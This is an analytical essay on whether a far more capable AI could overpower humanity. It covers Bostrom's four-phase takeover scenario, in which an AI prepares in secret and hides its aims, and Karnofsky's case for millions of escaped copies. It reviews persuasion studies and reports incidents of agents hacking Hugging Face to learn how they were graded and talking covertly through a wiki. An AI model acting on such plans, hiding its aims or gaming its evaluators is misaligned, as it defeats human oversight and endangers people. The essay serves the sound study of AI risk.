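One reply is that AI systems are unlikely to be in Alice's position, because they can read what people have written down. In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Russell predicts that once a general AI reads better than a child in kindergarten, it will soon have a much bigger knowledge base than any human has ever had. AI systems can also pass on what they know faster than people can. One reader of the LessWrong post estimates that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes.

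Francois Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, in its books, tools and institutions, and that no individual mind could get far ahead of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI answers with the board game Go in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Human knowledge of Go is also cultural. Players built it up by studying old games and learning from masters, and no person could reinvent it all and then beat the masters. The program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no clear reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific method.

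Overtaking accumulated human knowledge may be harder in other domains than in Go. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games and find out at once who won each of them. Most of the knowledge Henrich describes came from trying things in the world, where mistakes, such as eating a poisonous toad, can do more harm than losing a game. Yudkowsky's example shows that a machine can overtake accumulated human knowledge in one domain, but it doesn't show how many other domains resemble Go.

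Grace accepts much of this reply. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. But she notes that some knowledge isn't in any text, because people pick it up through habit and apprenticeship or inherit it built into objects. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the ideas of the people who designed the factory, even if neither the owner nor anyone on the internet can explain them. Grace expects AI systems to be able to learn from these sources too, if people give them the same opportunities.

 

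Her other reservation is that Bob's power depends on opportunities such as a job, legal rights and people who listen to him. An AI may have no property, vote or salary, and people could continue to withhold them.

The LessWrong post also suggests that the great divide between humans and chimpanzees may be that humans accumulate knowledge and chimpanzees hardly do. AI systems would accumulate knowledge as humans do, only faster and on a larger scale, and this difference may matter less. A reader replies by imagining a person who wakes for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. After a few such days, that person would find the world bewildering. So speed alone could create a very large gap, though only if fast AI systems were doing much of the world's work.

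### Ability, high office and income

If ability readily turned into power, the most able people would hold most of the power. Sweden has unusually good data on this because its army tested around 90% of the men in the relevant age groups, mostly at 18. The written test, scored from 1 to 9, covered problem solving, induction, and numerical, verbal, spatial and technical comprehension. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations.

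The men averaged 5.1, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 1.9. The table gives averages for 2011 and Barak and Edelman's calculations of how far they are above the general average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 679 |
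| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 640 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament scored higher than about three quarters of Swedish men, and the average doctor higher than almost nine in ten. Dal Bó and colleagues also give a higher figure for members of parliament, 0.84 standard deviations, which pools six elections from 1991 to 2010. The members' advantage is modest on either figure. If test ability alone decided who sat in parliament, all 349 members would have the top score of 9, which only about 4% of men achieve.

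Barak and Edelman conclude that societies don't choose their leaders for top intellectual ability, and that very capable AI systems might likewise end up as engineers and scientists while others lead. A defender of premise 2 could object that capability in the broad sense includes more than a written test measures. The army also had psychologists interview the men who scored at least 5 and rate their maturity, energy, initiative and emotional stability. The heads of large firms come first on this leadership score, but are only about 0.9 standard deviations above the average man.

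Ability does help people win political office. Scores rise from unsuccessful candidates to local councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains only a small part of this, because elected politicians also outscore their own siblings, and that gap is 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

The evidence on pay is similar. Grace very roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130, about the top 2%, earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. That advantage is useful but far too small to let anyone take over a country. In the Swedish data, the cognitive score has a correlation of only 0.17 with earnings adjusted for age, education, sector and place, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in adjusted earnings. This figure understates the value of ability, because able people raise their pay partly by getting more education.

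A more basic limitation of the Swedish figures is that they show how far people reward ability when they hand out power, since parties and voters give politicians their seats and boards appoint the heads of firms. They are weak evidence about whether a far abler agent, such as an AI, could take power that nobody wanted to give it. Many doctors may also prefer medicine to politics. The test does not distinguish between people more than 1.75 standard deviations above average (an IQ of about 126), so it cannot show what happens at the extremes.

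### Whether the human range is too narrow

Yudkowsky thinks comparisons between people are uninformative because all humans are so alike. In his reply to Chollet, he describes people as cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments. He adds that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

He argues from genetics that Einstein also lacked radically new mental machinery. Suppose a new ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance that one person has all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The complete ability then appears too rarely for natural selection to favour its parts strongly. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone has nearly all of it, so people differ mainly in details. On this view, the cleverest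 humans are a poor guide to the limits of intelligence, just as the cleverest chimpanzees are a poor guide to whether anyone could walk on the Moon.

Grace anticipates this objection and answers it with chess. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent when they play each other. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, which implies odds of 100,000 to 1. She puts the difference between an amateur and a program that moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points, based on guesses from an online forum. The human range could therefore be anywhere from five times as wide as the gap below it to somewhat narrower than that gap. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997, so they took around four decades to cross the human range.

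The guesses are too rough to establish much about the gap below human play, and practice accounts for much of the difference between a champion and a beginner. Still, the ratings show that people with similar brains can differ enormously in ability. Such differences decide nearly every chess game but have much weaker effects in politics and on pay, and the similarity of human brains cannot fully explain why those effects are weaker. Yudkowsky's point still holds in a narrower form: no human has ever been far ahead of everyone else in strategy, persuasion, science and speed all at once, and a superintelligence would be.

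### Corporations

A large company can design an airliner, which no individual could do. Its goals, such as profit, differ from those of most people, and it seeks money and influence. Grace takes the standard argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation" almost throughout. It would then follow that corporations are likely to destroy humanity or take control of its future. Since few people believe this, she suspects that the original argument is flawed too.

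She considers the natural replies that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, that corporations aren't intelligent enough, or that they don't pursue their goals coherently enough. She answers that anyone who relies on such a difference has to add it to the argument about AI and show that it holds there. The demand is reasonable, and defenders can meet part of it. A company that plans something terrible needs employees to carry it out, and they can refuse, resign or tell the police. An AI that could do the work with copies of itself would not face that obstacle, provided the copies cooperated.

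Companies are also less intelligent than their size suggests. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who agreed on their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Speech is a slow way to connect brains, so a thousand people don't think a thousand times as well as one. A single game is weak evidence, and committees are poorly suited to chess. A company building an airliner can divide the work among specialists, so it benefits far more from having many people. But its best strategic idea still has to come from a person, and other people can understand it.

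Corporations are also checked by other corporations, courts and governments with similar abilities. Under premise 4, AI would face no such check. The East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, faced only weak checks and came to rule much of India. It kept political power there until the British government took over in 1858.

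## How a more capable AI might overpower humanity

Unlike the East India Company, which had ships, soldiers and a treasury, an AI system would start out as a program on computers that belong to someone else. Premise 2 holds only if the system can get from there to a position where people can no longer overrule it.

Bostrom describes a single system that improves itself until nobody can match it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can predict the outcome without knowing how it would happen. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks hundreds of millions of systems no cleverer than people would be enough to overpower humanity. All four assume, for the sake of the argument, that the AI is trying to do so.

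### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over everyone else, so it depends on how quickly others can catch up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that rivals in past technology races usually finished between a few months and a few years apart. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

The value of such a gap depends on the pace of progress. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the useful work its AI can do doubles every year, the leader's advantage is about 1.4 to 1. If it doubles every month, the advantage is 64 to 1. This is why Bostrom expects a single project to pull away only if progress becomes extremely fast.

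The United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom suggests that human leaders hold back partly because they are content with what they have, unsure whether a grab for power would work and unable to organise one. He thinks an AI might not be held back by any of these things.

He then lists six "cognitive superpowers". A system has one when it is far better than the rest of civilisation at a strategically important task.

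| Superpower | What it would give an AI |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Research that makes the AI itself more capable |
| Strategising | Long-term plans that work against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Help from people, including those meant to confine it |
| Hacking | Computing power, money and control of networked machines |
| Technology research | New weapons, surveillance and manufacturing |
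| Economic productivity | Money for hardware, services and influence |

Bostrom argues that an AI that started with only the first of the six could use it to acquire the other five.

Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, human researchers do most of the work of improving the AI. In the second, the AI becomes better at AI research than they are and starts to improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier. By the end of this phase it has all the superpowers. In the third, it prepares in secret. It makes a long-term plan, gathers resources, and hides its real aims if people would object to them. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom adds that people might then die even if the AI doesn't attack them, because its building projects destroy their habitat.

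This is one possible sequence, not a forecast. It requires the second phase to be fast and the third to stay secret. If self-improvement took decades, people would have many chances to study weaker versions and catch some of them preparing.

There is now some evidence about the second phase, much of it from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*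 (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

So AI systems help people build better AI systems faster. But doubling the pace is still far from Bostrom's second phase, in which the AI needs no human researchers and its abilities might double within weeks.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case in "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, since naming its best plan would require planning as well as it does. But they argue that the outcome is still predictable, just as an amateur playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without knowing which moves he will make.

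They also argue that unknown technology favours the more capable side. In one comparison, an Aztec sees a Spanish ship on the horizon. The Aztec might guess that the strangers have better weapons, but could hardly guess that they have a stick that makes a loud noise and kills a man far away. The less people understand a field, the more likely it is to contain something that would astonish them, and people still understand rather little about their own brains, for example.

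Critics often reply that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but point out that physics allows much that nobody has built. Living cells, for instance, build copies of themselves, and no engineer can yet make anything comparable from scratch.

An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing how. Similarly, people who ask for a detailed AI takeover plan and then find a flaw in it have not shown that humans would win. But the amateur expects to lose because chess has fixed rules, equal starting armies and thousands of recorded games. Even a grandmaster cannot win with only a king. The comparison therefore assumes that the AI would start from a winnable position, which critics doubt.

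The Aztec example has a similar weakness. Spanish weapons surprised the Aztecs, but Cortés also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. Inventing, testing and manufacturing a new technology also usually takes many people several years. The argument from surprise is a good reason not to be certain that humans would win, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to lose.

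### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky repeats Bostrom's list of superpowers, then sets it aside to ask what would happen if AI systems were about as able as people and never improved. These systems would have no bodies, but they could do whatever a person can do when working from home on a computer. He argues that they could still outnumber humans and command more resources.

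This conclusion depends on the difference between training an AI, which is enormously expensive, and running it afterwards, which is cheap. Whoever has enough computers to train the first human-level system also has enough to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing such a system would need, and assumes that it arrives around 2036. A single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is the unit:

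- training the system takes 10³⁰ operations
- running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second
- 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time
- a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 3.2 × 10⁸ years.

The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky writes that this is more than a thousand times the number of staff at Google, more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies would then grow, because they could earn money to rent more computers and research how to use them more efficiently.

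The H100, an Nvidia chip that data centres have used since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. Running 300 million copies at once would take about 30 million of these chips at full speed. AI companies together own the equivalent of well over ten million, enough for more than 100 million copies. In practice the number would be lower, because programs seldom use more than about half of a chip's rated speed.

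Training has so far needed much less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at somewhat under 10²⁷ operations, less than a thousandth of his figure. If a run of 10²⁷ operations produced a human-level system, the same computing power would run about 300,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of a very large company. But developers own more chips than one training run uses, and a company with a million H100s could run up to ten million copies if each needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed.

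The rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. So if human-level systems appeared now, one developer could probably run a skilled AI workforce far larger than any employer has ever had, but smaller than Karnofsky's starting figure. To reach his total, the systems would have to spread to most of the world's AI chips or pay for new ones.

He expects people to help them do this, because using AI is profitable. Companies would put AI systems into their management, their factories and perhaps their weapons. If these systems all wanted to overthrow humans, most would behave well until they had a real chance of winning together, as people do before a revolution.

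Karnofsky accepts that switching off the computers, the obvious countermeasure, would hinder the AIs. But he expects a large population of them to find some property and hardware that humans could not shut down, chiefly by recruiting human allies. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most readers would find that alarming, even though the attackers have no bodies on Earth.

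Restricting AI to a few computers would not fully reassure Karnofsky. If running a human-level system is cheap and computers are for rent everywhere, a single escaped copy could earn money, rent more machines and multiply. He borrows Carl Shulman's image for this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Karnofsky's version is easier to defend than Bostrom's, because it doesn't require anything to be much cleverer than people. But it depends on the copies acting together against humans, which he assumes they would do. Numbers are also only a rough guide to power. India has 1.4 billion people and does not dominate the world, and 300 million new workers who all offer the same skills would push down the price of those skills. Copies of one program share its weaknesses, so a method that detects lies by one copy might work on all of them.

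### Electricity, chips and human hands

A population of AIs needs a great deal of equipment. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 30 million would use 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, not counting cooling. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years. The most advanced ones come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company and on materials from many other countries. People run the power stations, drive the lorries and replace the failed parts.

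An AI that turned openly against humans would therefore be attacking the people it needs to keep it running. It could end that dependence by building an economy of machines that needs no people, but this would require factories and robots and probably take years, and large factories are hard to hide.

Karnofsky answers that an AI could hire or deceive people to do the physical work, or operate robots remotely. Robots may become common enough for this. RAND, an American research institute, warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. RAND thinks that in most settings the benefits would outweigh the risks, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. In a scenario from another RAND report, the AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. That control is a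 premise of the exercise, so it isn't evidence that an AI could gain it.

How long an AI could go unnoticed is harder to judge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of its pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on "rogue deployment", in which AI agents would run inside a company without its permission. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in civil wars often go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity.

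An AI's dependence on people is a much better argument against human extinction than against domination. Kings depended on peasants for food and still ruled them. An AI that controlled the people who run the power stations would not need to replace them. Those workers would have some leverage, but only if enough of them could agree to stop work, and an AI good at persuasion or surveillance would try to prevent that.

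### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the most systematic attempt so far to work out whether an AI could kill everyone. The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" tries to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It considers only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. It sets a very high bar for extinction, which excludes the collapse of civilisation and even the death of almost everybody, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000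 alive.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate:

- Nuclear weapons would not be enough. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too spread out, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.
- Diseases were a plausible threat. The main obstacle is that isolated communities would cut themselves off, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way. The team could not say whether this was likely, but could not rule it out.
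- Ordinary carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Far more powerful greenhouse gases could do so if someone made enough of them, although it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's description of the climate scenario as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team also noted that an attacker could combine methods and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

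In every case the AI would have to aim to cause extinction, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep operating after the people who maintain it had gone. The last condition would be very hard to meet, because the power supply and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down as people died. The team concluded that extinction was implausible unless someone was deliberately aiming at it, and that it would be very difficult even then. Vermeer still thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

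The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objects that RAND considered the events in the wrong order. Once an AI had firm control, it would not need exotic technology or a sudden attack. Past genocides show that rulers can kill large populations by simple means, and an AI that could never lose power would have no need to hurry. The objection is sound for an AI that already has control, but the dispute over premise 2 is about how an AI would gain it.

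RAND's findings also apply only indirectly to domination, because an AI could dominate people without intending to kill them and while still depending on human workers. It would still need to control physical systems and be good at persuading people and concealing its actions. RAND considered only dangers that people already understand, so its study cannot refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the decisive technology to be one that nobody has thought of.

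### Persuasion

An AI without a body would have to act through people on almost every route to power, so it matters how well AI systems can influence them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 people in Britain, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Making the models larger or tailoring their arguments to the individual had less effect. Where the training and instructions increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy. Kobi Hackenburg told the University of Oxford (2025) that developers can tune very small models to be as persuasive as enormous ones.

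This finding is worrying for anyone concerned about propaganda, since small models are cheap and easy to get. But it weakens the case for premise 2. If persuasiveness depends more on special training than on size, a superintelligence might not be far more persuasive than a small model trained to persuade. The largest models in the experiment were far from superintelligent, though, so the trend may not continue.

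It is also easier to change people's opinions than to get them to act, and participants in *The Levers* didn't have to do anything afterwards. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition about an issue such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and give their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with people who had talked to a model about a neutral topic.

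The models that changed opinions most did not get the most people to sign a petition. Filling a conversation with facts was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. An AI seeking helpers might therefore do better to find people who already sympathize than to convert opponents. But signing a petition is a very small commitment, and the researchers paid participants to have the conversation.

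A study in November 2026 made it clearer how much this payment matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters. The voters had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, while others used the ordinary chatbot. Some of those with the ordinary chatbot then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

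One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted about 21% of the votes and the quiet persuasion about 1%.

Much of the difference arose because the persuasive chatbot had too few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money, and after five weeks they added news stories and suggested questions to steer people towards economics. Even so, 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. If only the other 60% changed their views, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06, still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may explain part of the remaining gap, because the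 researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.168 had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later.

These results make it hard to believe that an AI could slowly and secretly win over a whole population, at least with anything like today's chatbots. They are weaker evidence about whether it could find accomplices. If an AI wrote to ten million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers, but average opinion would hardly change. Experiments that measure averages cannot detect such recruitment, and ethics boards would be unlikely to approve an experiment that tried to recruit people for something dangerous.

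### Hacking, and what holds current systems back

Some of the evidence on hacking comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public models.

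In these cases the models were doing what the testers had asked, but in the wrong place, so the incidents are better evidence of ability than of any intent to escape. Intrusions can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic did not find one from January 2026 until August. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Nobody had been looking for the January incident at the time, and the model had presumably not tried to hide it, so a system that did try might go undetected for longer.

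In a case that involved more initiative, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses this and related cases. Some agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another, although they were not supposed to, and some attacked a software repository. That is a small-scale version of the coordination that Karnofsky assumes. The agents were apparently seeking good marks rather than power, and people found out what they had done. These cases don't show whether the agents could have broken into a well-defended target such as a military network.

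The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are safe, starting with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then addresses whether the models have bad goals and whether safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic is less sure of the safeguards, calling it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere.

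In October, METR's evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

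This judgement is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but unsettling about later ones. If a system is safe mainly because it is weak, it becomes more dangerous as it improves, unless training and safeguards improve too. This is roughly what we would expect from premise 2, although METR's opinion about current models is not evidence that a stronger one would win. There is also no reliable way to tell when the danger has arrived. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

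Of the abilities in these scenarios, hacking has the strongest evidence, because AI systems have already broken into real computers without their owners' permission. The ability to do AI research comes next, since AI has visibly sped up the work of at least one leading developer. Persuasion has been studied extensively, with mixed results. The effects are large when people agree to a conversation and tiny when the chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade them. The ability to survive without human workers has the least evidence. No AI system has run a power station or a chip factory without people, and a plan to kill everyone would depend on doing both.

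## How far skill makes up for fewer resources

An AI trying to take control would start with far less money, equipment and manpower than the people it had to overcome. Premise 2 can be true only if skill makes up for a disadvantage that large. Chess offers a way to measure the trade-off between skill and resources, because players of unequal strength have long played odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

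### Stockfish without its queen

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating. A player with rating A who meets an opponent with rating B should score, on average,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Two equal players can expect 0.5 each.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied this formula to a match against the chess engine Stockfish 14. titotal is a hobby player with a rating of about 1100, and Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549. The difference is 2,449 points, so

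E = 1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 10^6.12) ≈ 1/1,300,000.

On equal terms, titotal should therefore score about once in 1.3 million games. The formula is crude for such large gaps, and titotal suspects the real chance is even lower.

In 2023 titotal played chess against Stockfish with some of Stockfish's pieces removed. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and two out of four without two bishops. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win, a win rate of roughly 2%. titotal also played a few games against Stockfish without a knight and lost them all.

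titotal's method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left for setting traps.

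An extra rook is worth only one point less than two extra bishops, but titotal's win rate against Stockfish fell from about 50% with the bishops to 2% with the rook. A rook starts in the corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, so titotal was effectively playing the opening with equal forces. By the time the extra rook could help, the engine had usually won back most of the difference. Much of humanity's advantage over an AI may be like that rook, because armies and police forces are no help until people recognise a threat and agree to use them.

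titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a far stronger chess player. titotal answers that an amateur can beat even Stockfish, given an extra queen, and that for any lead in intelligence there is some disadvantage in resources that it cannot overcome. People who discovered a hostile AI early might have a large enough advantage. titotal doesn't claim to know what would correspond to an extra queen in a war with an AI, except that it would have to be much more than 30% more people, because generals have often beaten larger armies.

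This is a sound reply to the claim that the more intelligent side must win whatever its resources. But the 90% figure comes from ten games against an engine that wasn't designed to play without a queen.

### Engines trained for the handicap

An ordinary chess engine looks for the best move against the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against those replies, so its search is a poor guide to which moves might lead a human to make a mistake. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The engine often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing pawns, to get a chance of winning.

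The volunteers behind the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) have built versions for odds games. They trained some of them against programs that imitate human players and also changed how the engine searches. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) explains why the search mattered. An ordinary search explores a tree of possible continuations and, at each of the opponent's turns, concentrates more and more on whichever reply turns out best. If it runs long enough, Leela finds the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them, although a human might well have fallen for them.

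Joshi's version stops refining the opponent's replies after a fixed number of visits to a position. From then on it picks among the replies in the proportions it had reached by that point, so the imagined opponent stays fallible while the engine goes on improving its own play. Joshi tested both kinds of search without a queen against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
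|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra computation eventually made the engine worse at odds chess when it used ordinary search, but made it much better when the search modelled its opponent more realistically. The new search also raised the odds engines' ratings against humans online by about 150 points.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the strictest test so far, held in November 2025. Seventeen strong players, with an average rating of 2166, played 31 games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its rooks. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

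Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, which uses Stockfish to judge players' moves. Some players lost with an accuracy of 90% to 92%. Leela won by keeping positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something, then making up the rest of the difference through their smaller errors. It seldom won because of an obvious blunder.

The organisers estimate that a player would need a rating of about 2400, the level of an international master, to score 50% in slow games against Leela without a rook. By the Elo formula, an 1100 player would score about one point in 1,800 games, whereas titotal won about one game in 50 against Stockfish with the same handicap. The formula gives only a rough figure for such a large rating gap, but it suggests that an engine trained for the handicap is much harder to beat than one that merely plays excellent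 chess.

In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, Leela without a rook beat even the best humans. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela without a knight. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the larger handicap of a rook to make more of a difference, but he lost to Leela without a rook too, 9.5–4.5.

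Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and the human without one knight. The project offered $300 to the first titled player who met a minimum online rating and won more than half the points in a series of 30 blitz games. Only one player finished with a winning score, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700. He scored 20–14 overall, despite a losing record on his first day. The next best score was 25–32.

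*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that this version of the engine performed at a Lichess rating of around 2250 when the project introduced it. The 2026 estimate is about 2800. The earlier figure is for slower games, which favour the human, so not all of the increase comes from better play by the engine.

The estimates relevant to premise 2 changed worryingly quickly. In 2023 it was reasonable to conclude from titotal's games that an extra queen made an amateur safe. Leela's developers now think a player must be nearly as strong as an international master to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. People who measured how large an advantage they needed against one AI could be badly wrong about the next, even if it was no better at the ordinary game.

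### Time and practice

Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. Leela's rook-odds results correspond to a rating of 2321 in slow games and 2909 in blitz, a difference of about 600 points. Humans normally play about 500 points worse in blitz than in slow games, so playing fast seems to hurt them even more than usual in Leela's complicated positions. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points when most of the stronger players switched to a time limit that added one second per move, though some of that fall was due to the players' growing experience.

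Players with more pieces also gain by simplifying, as titotal did. In the five games that humans won in Jerusalem, they got through the complications to endings they could win. Leela tries to prevent this. In the queen-for-knight games, it often aimed for blocked positions, where its opponents could not easily make progress without giving back some of their extra material. Its opponents needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. In a conflict with an AI, simplifying might mean closing network connections and taking systems offline, which would leave the AI with fewer possible moves and people with fewer to check.

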